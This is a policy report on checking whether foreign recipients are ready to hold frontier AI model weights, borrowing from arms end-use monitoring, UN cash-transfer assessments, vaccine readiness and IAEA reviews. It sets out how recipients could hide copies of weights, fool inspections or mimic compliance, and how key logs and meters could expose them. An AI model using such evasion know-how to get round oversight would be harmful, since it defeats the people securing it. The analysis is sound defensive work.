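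Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on how rare the target is. Suppose a model searches 10,000 satellite images, ten of which show a missile launcher, and it finds 90% of the launchers but wrongly flags 1% of the other images. It will report nine real launchers and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its reports will be correct. These reports may be very useful to an analyst who checks each flagged image, but treating every report as a target would be disastrous.

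The ministry should specify in writing which decisions the model may inform, which actions it may take, and which officer answers for the result. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer who signs each decision without time to think is not exercising that judgment. Someone who receives 200 recommendations an hour has 18 seconds for each, and will approve most of them. The ministry can test whether officers are checking the recommendations by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch.

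Operators should train on examples of the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and learn how to stop it and report a problem. They should also practise working without it, since a failed machine or an expired key could make the model unavailable during an operation.

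## Checking readiness with the methods of arms transfers

A recipient can promise guards, filters and trained operators, but the provider needs to verify that they exist. The United States has had the same problem for decades with foreign buyers of sensitive weapons. Its officials check buyers before delivery and keep checking afterwards, under largely public rules. An AI provider can adopt most of the pre-delivery checks, but the main post-delivery check is counting weapons by serial number, and the provider needs a substitute for that.

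Two programmes carry out checks after delivery, known as end-use monitoring. The Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales between governments, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers weapons that companies sell abroad directly (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Golden Sentry follows a weapon from delivery to disposal. Blue Lantern is closer to a spot check. Officials pick exports that look risky and find out whether the buyer is genuine and the goods arrived. They make some of these checks before the State Department grants a licence.

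The difference matters because most frontier models belong to companies. A developer that sells a model to a foreign ministry under an export licence is in much the same position as an arms exporter whose sales fall under Blue Lantern. Its government may check the buyer once or not at all, so the developer has to arrange its own inspections by contract. Golden Sentry is the better guide to what those inspections should cover.

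### From request to delivery

A sale between governments starts with a letter of request from the buyer. The State Department decides whether the sale suits American foreign policy, and the armed services advise on the technology. Congress receives notice of large sales and can block them with a joint resolution.

The buyer then signs a contract called a letter of offer and acceptance. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the manual that Pentagon officials follow, lists the buyer's promises in this contract. The buyer agrees to use the item only for its intended purpose and not to pass it to anyone without written American consent. The buyer also agrees to give the item "substantially the same degree of protection" as the United States does and to let American officials observe how it is used.

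Transferring classified technology usually requires a further agreement, in which the two governments promise to protect each other's secrets, show them only to cleared people who need them, and report any leak. One agreement can cover many sales.

Officials also decide which version of the weapon to release. The United States generally exports Abrams tanks without the depleted-uranium armour its own army uses. India received American transport and patrol aircraft with commercial radios instead of some secure equipment, because it did not sign the necessary communications agreement until 2018. A buyer's security arrangements can therefore determine both whether it gets a weapon and which version it gets.

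The most sensitive items are subject to a stricter form of Golden Sentry called enhanced monitoring. For most of these, inspectors from the American armed services survey the buyer's storage site against a physical-security standard, and no item may go to a site they have not certified. If the site falls short, the buyer must fix the fault or add an approved substitute safeguard before delivery. American officials check every year that these substitutes are still in place. If a change takes the site below the standard, the site must be certified again. The sale includes the cost of certification and usually also training, manuals and technical support.

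### Storing and counting Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile that one person can carry, which makes it useful to terrorists and easy to smuggle. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) lists three things to consider before placing an item under enhanced monitoring: whether its loss would deprive the United States of a critical military or intelligence advantage, whether it contains encryption that protects military communications, and whether attackers could easily carry and hide it. The weights of a leading model would probably meet the first criterion and arguably the third, since they fit on a pocket-sized drive.

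The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's standard terms for portable anti-aircraft missiles require buyers outside NATO, Japan, Australia and New Zealand to keep the missiles in earth-covered bunkers of reinforced concrete, behind steel vault doors with two padlocks. Buyers must store the keys separately so that nobody can enter alone. The site must have a fence at least six feet high with a one-foot overhang, and guards or an alarm system must monitor it at all times.

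The buyer must store the gripstock, the reusable part that fires the missile, far enough from the missiles that a break-in at one site does not endanger the other. The buyer may put the two together only for actual or imminent fighting, live-fire training, testing, or the defence of important sites. Repairs inside the guidance system take place under American control.

| Who counts | What they count | How often |
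|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All missiles | Monthly |
| Buyer | Missiles with operational units, by serial number | Every three months |
| Buyer | Missiles in depots and bases, by serial number | Every six months |
| American officials | Missiles by serial number, with access to the buyer's records | Yearly |

Two people must carry out each of the buyer's counts. Inspectors, however, normally left sealed crates closed under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring (EUM) STINGER Missile and Gripstock Inventory Standardized Procedures* (2005), a checklist the Pentagon has since replaced. They assumed the missile was inside if the seal looked original and the humidity indicator was blue.

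The checklist also explains how a thief could get around the seal. He could cut the band around a stack of crates, take a missile out through the bottom of one, and put the empty crate back in the middle of the stack. Inspectors therefore looked for missing bands and crates that felt too light. The Pentagon issued the checklist after the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in 2004 that records of Stingers sold abroad were incomplete and that inspection methods varied.

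### What happened in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 severely strained this system. Most American embassy staff left Kyiv, and on 18 February the US commander in Europe suspended enhanced monitoring in Ukraine. Thousands of missiles and other items that required this monitoring arrived in the following months.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that, as of 2 June 2023, items worth $1.005 billion out of a total of $1.699 billion (59%) were overdue for inventory. An item is overdue if it has not been inventoried within 90 days of its entry in the American database, or within a year of its last inventory.

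The investigators also drew a random sample of 303 items. Between February 2022 and March 2023, American staff inventoried 15 of them in Ukraine and 47 at transit hubs in a neighbouring country, while Ukrainian forces inventoried 73. At most 45% of the sample was therefore inventoried. On 1 April 2023, 192 items, or 63%, were overdue for an inventory.

The war was only part of the reason. The Americans had too few staff at the hubs and could not move freely inside Ukraine, but the Pentagon also had no procedure for enhanced monitoring in a war zone until December 2022. It lacked adequate controls on what went into the database, and its staff did not insist on prompt reports of losses. In May 2023, officials responsible for one type of air-to-air missile still did not know that a rule from the previous December required them to send serial numbers before shipment.

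A later report, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), found that the overdue share, by number of items, fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, largely because Ukrainian forces began sending inventory reports every quarter. Record-keeping improved, but the drop is weaker evidence of control than it appears, because American staff took items off the overdue list when Ukraine reported them as fired, lost or destroyed. Ukraine later found 421 of these items and listed them as on hand.

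The records still had gaps. Of the items overdue in April 2024, 67% had entered Ukraine in 2022, and 91% of those had no recorded inventory since then. The investigators thought Ukrainian forces had probably fired many of them. The database also had no inventory data for 30% of the items that other countries had passed on to Ukraine with the State Department's approval. No agreement required anyone to tell the military offices that kept the records about these transfers. In March 2024 GAO found that staff sometimes recorded deliveries as complete while the items were still on their way.

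None of these figures measures theft. The first evaluation did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons, and an overdue missile could have been safe in a bunker. Ukraine was also an extreme case, so its figures are weak evidence of how often peacetime inspections fall behind. But the causes are ordinary enough to affect a provider of AI models too. Staff did not know the rules, different offices kept separate records, and the checks depended on people being able to travel.

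### Applying the steps to AI models

| Step | For a weapon | For a model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy review | Officials judge the buyer and the purpose | They also consider how soon an open equivalent will appear | Yes |
| Agreement on secrets | Protects classified technology | Must name the weights | Yes, with changes |
| Choice of version | Leaves out armour, radios or software | Offers an older, smaller or more specialised model | Yes, if the dangerous ability is really absent |
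| Site certification | Covers bunkers, locks and guards | Also covers networks, software and access to the weights | Yes, but needs more frequent renewal |
| Training and support | Prepares operators and mechanics | Prepares operators, testers and incident staff | Yes |
| Inventory by serial number | Reveals a missing missile | Shows only that the original is present | No |

The promise not to pass the item on needs the most rewriting for AI models. A missile remains one object, but a recipient can compress a model, fine-tune it, or train another model on its answers. The contract should say that the ban on onward transfer also covers models made in these ways. Otherwise a ministry could give a fine-tuned version to its contractor and argue, perhaps in good faith, that it was a different model.

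An agreement between governments on classified information may not protect a company's weights, because they are a trade secret and usually unclassified. The developer's government could classify the transferred copy, or the two governments could extend the agreement to cover it. Classification would trigger the recipient's existing rules on clearances and leaks, but it might also keep out foreign engineers whom the developer needs for repairs. If the governments are unwilling to do either, the developer has to put equivalent duties in its own contract, which is harder to enforce against a state.

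Reduced versions are a promising idea to borrow if the provider removes an ability and not just the model's willingness to use it. A model trained to refuse cyber requests is not a reduced version, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals at little expense. A smaller or older model does have less ability. Leaving dangerous subjects out of the training data should also help, although a recipient with readable weights and suitable material could teach the model those subjects.

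The right reduction depends on the recipient's purpose. A health ministry loses little if its model can't find software flaws. The cyber-defence agency in the earlier example needs that ability, so the choice is probably between the newest model and its predecessor. Theft of the older model would do less harm because open models are closer to matching it.

In principle, site certification also works well for transfers of AI models. The rule against delivery to an uncertified site is especially useful because it prevents a provider from accepting a promise to fix the problem later. A concrete bunker that meets the standard today will probably still meet it in ten years, so a yearly inspection is enough for the building. But a single software update can make a server room fail the standard, so the machines need a new check whenever their software changes. Remote attestation can provide this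 check.

The American armed services accept one another's certificates for weapons in the same risk category. Developers could do the same for sites at the same security level, so that a ministry using several models would not face repeated inspections. But one inspector's mistake would then expose every developer's weights at that site.

Storing missiles apart from their gripstocks resembles a sealed deployment, in which the provider keeps the key away from the encrypted weights. But a missile is stored apart from its gripstock nearly all the time, while a model in daily use always has its weights decrypted in memory. Separating the key therefore protects the model mainly during delivery, in backups and when the machines are off.

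Inspections of model recipients need much shorter notice than inspections of arms buyers. For a planned compliance visit, the Pentagon confirms 90 days ahead which items it wants to see. That much notice does limited harm with missiles, because a buyer that has lost one cannot easily produce another with the right serial number. But a recipient that has made an extra copy of a model can delete it in minutes and restore it from a hidden drive after the inspectors leave.

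### Evidence to replace the count

Since no inspection can rule out a hidden copy, a provider has to look for signs of copying in several independent records.

In a sealed deployment, the provider can keep a list of approved chips, much as the Pentagon keeps a list of serial numbers. The key server records each request for the decryption key, including which chip made it, what software the machine was running and whether it received the key. The provider compares this record with the list every month. A request from an unlisted chip needs an explanation. So does a recipient's report that a machine worked all month when the record shows that it never renewed an expired key. Either the report is wrong or the weights reached the machine in some other way.

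Access logs record which people and programs opened the weights or changed the software around them. The site should send each entry immediately to a second system that the site's administrators cannot alter, because a thief who controls the first system will try to delete the evidence. The provider can then compare the entries with work orders and should investigate any mismatch, such as a technician opening a server on a night when no repair was due.

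A meter on the cable leaving the model's machines provides a further check. Suppose staff receive 10,000 answers a day, averaging 2,000 tokens each. At four bytes per token, that is about 2.4 gigabytes a month, or perhaps 10 with encryption and formatting. If the meter shows 100 gigabytes for the month, about 90 are unexplained. That is nearly half the size of the reference model after it has been compressed by 80%.

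Most of these records can be collected without travel, which is a clear advantage over the inventories in Ukraine. A machine with a connection can attest every night, even from a city under bombardment. The provider can also borrow the idea of an overdue item by setting a deadline for each machine's next attestation and each batch of logs. On a classified network with no outside connection, staff would have to carry the records out on a drive, and the provider would depend on the recipient to deliver them complete.

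The records become less reliable as the recipient gains control. Under full custody there are no key releases to record, and the recipient runs the logs and the meter. Its government could order staff to falsify the readings and logs. Even in a sealed deployment, someone who extracts the weights through a physical attack may leave no trace in the key records. Evidence from a recipient with readable weights is therefore similar to Ukraine's reports on its own missiles. It can be useful and honest, but the provider cannot independently confirm it.

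Before the Pentagon accepts a buyer's own reports, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency requires a senior commander to explain why American inspections are impossible and the buyer to sign a description of how it will count. The database then marks each item as "Observed by Partner Nation", so that nobody mistakes the entry for an American inspection. A model provider should likewise label its evidence to show whether it or the recipient made the observation.

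### Three objections to the American system

Critics say Golden Sentry gives officials much more information about where a weapon is than about how its owner uses it. In 2022, GAO reviewed equipment given to Central American states and similarly found that the programme was not designed to verify how recipients used the equipment. In one case, Guatemala had been given vehicles to use against traffickers but sent them past the American embassy in what looked like intimidation.

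The Pentagon can order a special assessment of suspected misuse, but only after someone raises the suspicion. An owner with full custody of a model could use it to spy on journalists and still pass every security inspection. The problem is smaller with hosted access, where the provider can see the requests if the contract allows it. Site certification should therefore never count as evidence of acceptable use.

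Politics can also override the checks. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to push through about $8 billion in arms sales, mainly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, without the usual congressional review. The president then vetoed Congress's attempt to block the sales. In Ukraine, arms deliveries continued after the inspectors left.

The decision on Ukraine was defensible, since the country could have lost the war while waiting for inspectors. Such exceptions are harder to justify for model weights, because one theft gives away the whole model, and an ally in an emergency can get hosted access within hours without a certified building. No procedure can stop a determined president, but a provider can at least make exceptions visible by requiring a named senior official to sign each one, with a reason and an end date. The 2026 American rules require a general,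 an admiral or a civilian of similar rank to sign a recommendation that an item needs enhanced monitoring. This presumably keeps the list short, because inspections cost money. For frontier weights, strict checks should be the default, and relaxing them should require a senior official's signature.

Finally, buyers may refuse inspection. A defence ministry has good reason to keep foreigners away from its networks, since inspectors may learn more than whether its security measures work. The Pentagon already makes some allowance for this by letting NATO members, Australia and New Zealand assess their own holdings of controlled American encryption equipment. In most other countries, American staff or custodians do the assessment. If a buyer doesn't let a compliance team in, the team gives it an unfavourable report.

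A provider of models could similarly accept attestation records and a report by the recipient's national cyber agency in place of some visits. This is less intrusive, but it requires confidence in that agency, which may answer to the same minister as the recipient. The provider also has less bargaining power than an arms supplier, because a ministry that dislikes the conditions can download an open model a few months behind the frontier and accept no inspection. The ministry will probably tolerate inspectors only if the closed model is much better for its purpose. If it refuses, the provider can offer hosted access, which leaves no weights at the ministry's site to inspect.

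## Checking readiness with the methods of aid and civil nuclear cooperation

Weapons inspectors mostly decide whether a site meets a standard. Aid agencies and nuclear advisers often work with recipients that aren't expected to meet one at first, so they have learned to provide a little at a time, help fix the shortcomings and check again. An AI provider can do the same as long as it can still cut off access to the model. It can do this with hosted access and, less reliably, with a sealed deployment.

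### How UN agencies rate a partner before sending cash

UN agencies pay governments and charities to carry out much of their work. UNDG's *Harmonized Approach to Cash Transfer (HACT) Framework* (2014) describes how the UN's development programme, children's fund and population fund decide how closely to monitor that money. They start with a desk review of the country's public finances. An outside firm then carries out a "micro-assessment" of the partners that will handle the most money or raise other concerns.

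The firm visits the partner, interviews staff, reads documents and follows sample transactions through the accounts. Its questionnaire, described in the UN Partner Portal's *Terms of Reference (TOR) for Partner Capacity/ Micro Assessment* (2022), covers eight areas: organisation, people, activities, reporting, assets and stock, procurement, sub-partners, and systems. The assessor rates the risk behind each answer as low, moderate, significant or high, and scores it from one point for low to four for high. Key questions count double unless the risk is low.

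The overall rating depends on where the total falls between the lowest and highest possible scores. Up to 15% of the way is low risk, up to 30% moderate, up to 50% significant, and anything above that high. Suppose there are four ordinary questions, and the assessor rates one significant, one moderate and two low. The total is 7 on a scale from 4 to 16, which is 25% of the way, so the partner is a moderate risk. If the question rated significant is a key question, the total is 10 on a scale from 4 to 20, which is 37.5% of the way, so the partner is a significant risk.

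Even when a bad answer to a key question counts double, good answers elsewhere can offset it. With 40 questions, ten of them key, scores range from 40 to 200, and a partner scoring 64 or less is rated low risk. A partner with the worst possible answer to three key questions and low risk on everything else scores 61, which is still low risk. An agency can correct for this because it also considers past experience and other assessments. For model weights, the provider should treat the key questions as minimum conditions and leave them out of the average.

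The rating then guides how often the agency checks the partner. The framework suggests this schedule for a five-year programme:

| Risk rating | Spot checks of the accounts | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One a year, except in the audit year | One, in the third or fourth year |
| Moderate | One or two a year, except in audit years | Second and fourth years |
| Significant or high | Set by each agency | Every year |

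The rating also influences how the agency pays the partner. The agency can advance cash, pay the partner's suppliers directly, or reimburse the partner afterwards. An advance normally covers no more than three months of spending, so if a partner spends $4 million a year, the agency has about $1 million at risk at any time. The agency can withhold the next advance if the accounts look wrong.

A partnership can continue after a poor rating. The assessor lists each weakness with a recommendation, and the partner says what it will do, such as train its bookkeepers within a month. Partners that improve can earn a better rating and face fewer checks. A rating lasts at most one programme cycle, and the agency may order a new assessment sooner if the partner's management or procedures change significantly. A partner that should have had an assessment but never had one counts as high risk.

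This default is sensible for money, since an agency can send a small amount and audit it heavily. A provider can similarly give an unknown customer a few accounts on a hosted model and monitor them closely. It cannot start small with readable weights, because the first transfer would give the customer the whole model.

### Vaccine readiness in 128 countries

In November 2020, shortly before the first COVID-19 vaccines won approval, the World Bank, the World Health Organization (WHO) and their partners began assessing whether poorer countries could deliver them. World Bank's *Assessing Country Readiness for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) gives early results for 128 low- and middle-income countries and territories. The assessment used 50 indicators in ten areas:

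- planning and coordination
- budgeting
- regulation
- choice of priority groups, and disease surveillance
- service delivery
- training and supervision
- monitoring and evaluation
- cold storage and logistics
- vaccine safety surveillance
- public communication

Countries could repeat the assessment until they had closed their gaps. The tool produced a running list of unfinished tasks, and a companion tool estimated what each would cost. A finance ministry or donor could therefore see what to pay for, which they could not have learned from a single score.

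By February 2021, 85% of the countries had a national vaccination plan and 68% had systems to monitor vaccine safety. Only 30% had a process for training the many vaccinators they would need, and 27% had a strategy for persuading people to get vaccinated. Countries were furthest behind on tasks that involved large numbers of people outside the ministry.

A country's general capacity was a poor guide to its readiness. Income per head explained only about 10% of the variation in readiness scores, and countries with good child vaccination programmes were not much readier than others. The World Bank points out that vaccinating infants as they are born is a different task from vaccinating millions of adults in a few months. Similarly, a recipient that guards secret documents well is not necessarily ready to run a frontier model.

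### What happened when the vaccines arrived

Delivery went badly at first in the poorest countries. By December 2021, COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, had supplied low-income countries with enough doses to give 22% of their people at least one. Coverage was 9%, according to 3ie, a research organisation that worked on an evaluation of the scheme. It attributes the gap partly to weak delivery capacity, but also to falling demand, a lack of political will and vaccines that arrived close to expiry.

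Forty countries in WHO's African region averaged 33% on the readiness assessment in late 2020, against a target of 80%, as *Public health round-up* reported. A year after vaccination began, only 6.8% of the region's people were fully vaccinated. *The first year of COVID-19 vaccine roll-out in Africa* (Masresha, Sanchez Ruiz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed reports from 22 of the countries and found that all of them described a serious shortage of vaccines and money. Because a vaccine shortage would have limited even well-prepared countries, the low coverage does not by itself confirm the assessment.

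A fair test would compare each country's score with its later vaccination coverage while allowing for vaccine supply. *Universal Health Coverage and Preparedness Payoffs* (Rasooly, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close, but it used an older, more general self-assessment of readiness for health emergencies and could not allow for supply. Countries with higher scores before the pandemic vaccinated more of their people in 2021 and 2022 (a correlation of 0.66), and the link held after allowing for income.

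Results for deaths are less consistent and depend on when deaths are measured. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared another preparedness score with death rates in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries rated better prepared had higher death rates. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 those countries had lower death rates.

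Assessments probably work best when they closely match the task and take place shortly before it. *Scaling Adolescent Immunity* describes vaccination campaigns against human papillomavirus, a cause of cervical cancer, in four West African countries. Each country used a WHO readiness tool four to six weeks before launch. Three scored above 99% and reached at least 88% of their target group. Ghana, whose largest gap was in vaccine management, scored 88.9%, reached 84.5% and wasted the most vaccine. Four countries are far too few to prove that the tool predicts success, but the assessments came early enough for the countries to fix problems before launch.

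Help with closing gaps also has to arrive on time. An evaluation published by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, found that by the end of 2021 countries had made effective use of only a small share of the money for vaccine delivery. A health official in Cameroon described waiting more than four months for funds. From 2022 a new partnership gave intensive help to 34 countries with vaccination coverage below 10%. Their average coverage rose from 3% to 28% by May 2023, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Vaccines had also become plentiful by then, so the help explains only part of the rise.

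A provider that finds a gap in a recipient's security should agree immediately on who will pay to close it and by when. Otherwise the model may be ready to transfer long before the guards and engineers are ready to protect it.

### The IAEA's Milestones approach

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes and inspects civil nuclear energy, first published its Milestones approach in 2007 to help governments prepare for their country's first nuclear power station. The approach covers 19 infrastructure issues. Some concern the plant itself, such as the site, the electricity grid, fuel and waste. Others concern the institutions around it, including laws, the regulator, financing, trained staff, emergency planning, security and safeguards (checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons).

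A government works on all 19 issues in each of three phases, to a higher standard each time. For staffing, it might first estimate how many engineers it needs, then set up training, and finally have qualified operators in the control room. Each phase ends in a milestone. The IAEA estimates that the whole process takes 10 to 15 years.

At a government's request, the IAEA also sends a team to conduct a peer review called an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. The country first evaluates itself against the conditions for its phase. IAEA staff and outside experts then read the evidence, interview officials for about a week and identify the conditions that still need work. The review is advisory, and the IAEA does not license reactors.

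The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone through all three phases.

| Phase | What the country must be ready to do at the end | The UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make an informed commitment to nuclear power | Published its nuclear policy in April 2008 |
| 2 | Invite bids or negotiate a contract for a plant | Passed a nuclear law and created a regulator in 2009; chose a South Korean group to build four reactors that December |
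| 3 | Commission and operate the first plant | Began construction in July 2012; licensed the first reactor to operate in February 2020 |

Events did not follow the table's order exactly. The first IAEA review team arrived in January 2011, more than a year after the UAE had chosen its builder, so the country could not have used the review to judge whether it was ready to sign. But the team came before construction began, when the country could still act on its advice.

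The most useful check came at the end. The first reactor was largely complete by the spring of 2018, but the operating company reviewed its own readiness and postponed loading fuel, partly to give its staff more time to train. An IAEA team reviewed the final phase that summer. The regulator issued the operating licence about a year and a half later, and the reactor began commercial operation in April 2021, roughly four years later than planned. Few AI projects have accepted a similar delay to give the people who would run the system time to prepare.

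The UAE is only one case, and it was unusually favourable because the country could afford to hire experienced foreign staff and let a reactor stand idle, which many countries considering nuclear power could not. Its programme took 13 years from policy to commercial operation, while a frontier model may lose its lead over open models in six months, so a provider cannot repeat a process like this for each model. It can assess the institutions that change slowly, such as the law, the vetting office and the incident team, and then check only the additional requirements of each new model.

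Civil nuclear cooperation also offers a precedent for limiting what a recipient gets. In its 2009 agreement with the United States, the UAE committed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two processes that can produce material for a bomb. It buys its fuel abroad and gets the electricity without the most dangerous part of the technology, much as a customer of a hosted model gets the model's answers without its weights.

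### A staged path for AI

The cyber-defence agency in the earlier example needs a sealed deployment, but it could start with hosted access and invented data while builders prepare the secure room. The periods below are suggestions and would depend on the model and the site.

| Stage | What the agency receives | Evidence needed before it starts | Help from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited hosted access | Accounts for about 20 named people, and no sensitive data | A legal basis, an official who answers for use, a contact who can be reached at any hour | Training and model instructions |
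| 2. Wider hosted access | More users, and agents working on a practice network | Six months of records showing prompt closure of old accounts and prompt incident reports | Staff to review the agency's first alerts |
| 3. Rehearsal on site | An open model, encrypted and run exactly as the closed one would be | A finished room, vetted staff, approved hardware | Engineers, and testers to attack the site |
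| 4. Sealed deployment | The closed model, with a key that lasts one week at first | Three months of successful rehearsal, no minimum condition failed, an export licence | Updates, and experts on call |

The rehearsal is the most valuable stage because the agency uses a model that anyone can download, so its mistakes don't put secret weights at risk. Staff can try installing patches and recovering from a power cut or a lost connection to the key server. The provider learns whether the site works in practice, and the agency can keep the open model as a fallback in case the provider withdraws the closed one.

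Records from the early stages provide only limited evidence. Suppose 40 people leave the agency or change jobs in six months, and the agency closes all their accounts on time. By the rule used earlier for pilots, the provider can be 95% confident only that the agency misses fewer than about 7.5% of closures. That limit falls as the agency closes more accounts without a miss. After a year without lapses, the provider might extend the key's validity from a week to the 30 days that the agency wants for long outages.

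The provider should reassess the site every year and after any major change, such as a new contractor, a reorganisation or a much more capable model. If the site fails, the provider should move the agency back a stage. The final stage is the sealed deployment, because good behaviour does not give the agency a need for readable weights.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford paper, outlines readiness prerequisites for whole countries in the Global Majority, which broadly means Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Its framework has three aims, which are to share AI's economic gains, to transfer technology and build capacity, and to prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. The staged path addresses only the second and third, in a much narrower setting.

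The country and the organisation need separate assessments, just as the UN assesses a country's financial system separately from each partner. A capable agency may operate in a state with no law against misusing AI, and an agency in a well-governed state may never close old accounts. Country-level prerequisites can help a donor decide what to fund, but a provider also needs evidence about the particular organisation and building before it releases a key.

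### When recipients learn to pass the assessment

The main criticism of readiness assessments is that recipients learn to produce what assessors look for. The development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that survive by looking like dangerous ones. For example, a government under pressure from donors passes a model procurement law, sets up an anti-corruption office and publishes a strategy. Donors keep funding it because it looks able to buy goods honestly, but its officials buy goods the same way as before.

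The vaccine results fit this pattern, since far more countries had a plan than a way to train vaccinators. They do not prove it, because a sensible government would also write the plan first. But an assessor who looked only at plans would have rated most of these countries ready.

AI transfers are especially open to mimicry. A consultant can write an excellent security policy in a week, possibly with a language model's help, and the ministry's staff may never read it. A long list of requirements makes this worse. Pritchett and his colleagues warn that asking a weak organisation to do too much too soon can overwhelm it, so that it can deliver only appearances. This is another reason to add duties in stages.

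The best way to check whether a recipient's documents describe real practice is to watch the recipient do the work. Each important document should have an exercise that tests this.

| Document | Exercise | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved users | On a random day, testers try the logins of people who left last month | None of them works |
| Incident plan | The provider calls at 2 a.m. to report a stolen password | The night shift closes the account within 30 minutes |
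| Update procedure | An urgent patch arrives on the eve of a public holiday | Staff test and install it by the agreed deadline |
| Two-person rule | A senior official, by arrangement with the testers, asks one custodian to approve a change alone | The custodian refuses and reports the request |

A recipient may pass a single exercise by luck. A night shift that handles such calls correctly only 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing one exercise and a 34% chance of passing three in a row. The provider should therefore repeat the exercises, vary them and give no warning, because the recipient will otherwise rehearse for them as carefully as it prepared its documents. A few officials must still know in advance, so that nobody calls the police or shuts down a real service.

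Exercises test only competence, so a government that plans to steal the weights can pass every one. They also disrupt work, and a ministry may resent foreigners who try to trick its staff. The two sides can reduce the friction by letting the national cyber agency run some exercises while the provider observes, and by testing the provider's own emergency line.

More broadly, Pritchett and his colleagues advise letting organisations find their own solutions to real problems and judging them by results. A provider can follow this advice by requiring the agency to close stolen accounts within 30 minutes and letting it choose the method. The provider can leave less to the agency when it comes to protecting the weights, because a failed experiment there could not be undone.

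### Do readiness rules keep poorer states out?

Strict requirements favour rich recipients. The security team that RAND suggests for SL4 would cost about $15 million a year at the salaries assumed earlier, which a wealthy defence ministry can afford but a small country's health ministry cannot. The states that wrote the rules already have the technology and may want fewer competitors. Many developing countries similarly complain that a treaty promises them peaceful nuclear technology but suppliers decide who is ready for it. A state that fails the test also loses the chance to learn by doing, so it may fail again.

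The objection is strong against restrictions on hosted access but weak against the security standard for weights. A stolen model can harm people everywhere, including in poor countries whose hospitals and banks have the weakest defences, so lowering that standard may not help them. But the risk from stolen weights doesn't justify refusing hosted access to a health ministry that wants help with medical records or training nurses. Providers could also make hosted access cheaper in poorer countries, one of the options Clare and colleagues describe.

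Readiness does not depend on wealth alone, either. The weak link between income and vaccine scores suggests that a poor country can prepare well for a specific task. However, that study left out rich countries, and guarding a model may depend more on money than planning a vaccination campaign does.

A group of states could share one sealed deployment to depend less on a foreign supplier's hosted service. If five states split the $15 million, each would pay $3 million a year, and there would be one site to protect instead of five. The host country would gain some power over its neighbours, so the group would need to agree on who may use the model and when the host may switch it off. They might fail to agree, but sharing would be an option for states that could never afford a site alone.

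A provider that takes the objection seriously should publish its requirements, explain every refusal and set a deadline for its own decision. Without one, it can keep a country out indefinitely by never finishing the assessment. The UN Partner Portal, for example, allows eight weeks for a micro-assessment. The provider or its government should also pay for some of the guards, training and equipment the recipient lacks, especially when it wants the transfer for strategic reasons. If the provider demands a standard that a poor state cannot meet and offers no help to reach it, the state has good reason to see the assessment as a refusal in practice.

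## A worked readiness decision

Suppose the cyber-defence agency from the earlier examples formally requests the reference model. It wants the model in its own building, on a classified network with no outside connection, and would prefer full custody. The case and all its dates, scores, probabilities and sums of money are invented. The arithmetic illustrates how a provider could reach a verdict and is not an estimate of what a real transfer would cost.

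### The purpose, and the forms that serve it

In its first letter, the agency gives its purpose as "strengthening national cyber-defence", which could justify almost any use of the model. The provider asks for a specific task. The agency replies that it wants to find and repair flaws in 400 programs that the government uses. Of these, 240 are open-source or commercial code that the agency may lawfully send abroad. The other 160 are classified.

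Real agencies have similar aims. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. An official, however, told SecurityWeek that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but had not necessarily exploited them in that time. A national cyber-defence agency may also have to ask for such a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the US agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had no access to Mythos while more than 40 organisations were testing it.

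Hosted access would serve the 240 unclassified programs but not the classified ones. A sealed deployment with a key server inside the network would serve all 400. Full custody would also serve them all, but the agency cannot name a task that requires readable weights. Its real concern is losing access, as allies did without warning in June 2026.

An open model stored on the classified network would address that concern, and the agency could start using it on the 160 classified programs straight away. The provider should therefore compare a sealed deployment with hosted access plus an open model, since the second option doesn't require the agency to hold any closed weights.

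### Ten minimum conditions

The provider inspects the site from 12 to 16 April 2027, using a small open model in place of the real one. Failing any of these conditions blocks a sealed deployment.

| Condition | Evidence accepted | Evidence refused | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security: nobody works alone on the machines that hold the weights | Exercise in which a senior official asks custodians to break the rule | Signed two-person policy | Failed: two of five custodians agreed |
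| Security: hardware limits outgoing data | Attempt to extract a dummy file | Network diagram | Met |
| Security: every machine runs approved software | Signed attestation record from each machine | Purchase invoices | Met |
| Security: the key server resists tampering | Inspection, and an attempt to open the case | Manufacturer's brochure | Failed: server in an ordinary rack |
| Operation: staff can install an urgent patch within 48 hours | Timed exercise over a weekend | Written update procedure | Met |
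| Operation: every shift can stop the model within 30 minutes | Unannounced drill at night | Duty roster | Failed: 70 minutes |
| Monitoring: every request leads to a named person | Tracing of 50 random requests, and trials of former employees' logins | List of approved users | Met |
| Monitoring: administrators cannot erase the logs | Attempt to delete an entry | Screenshot of the settings | Met |
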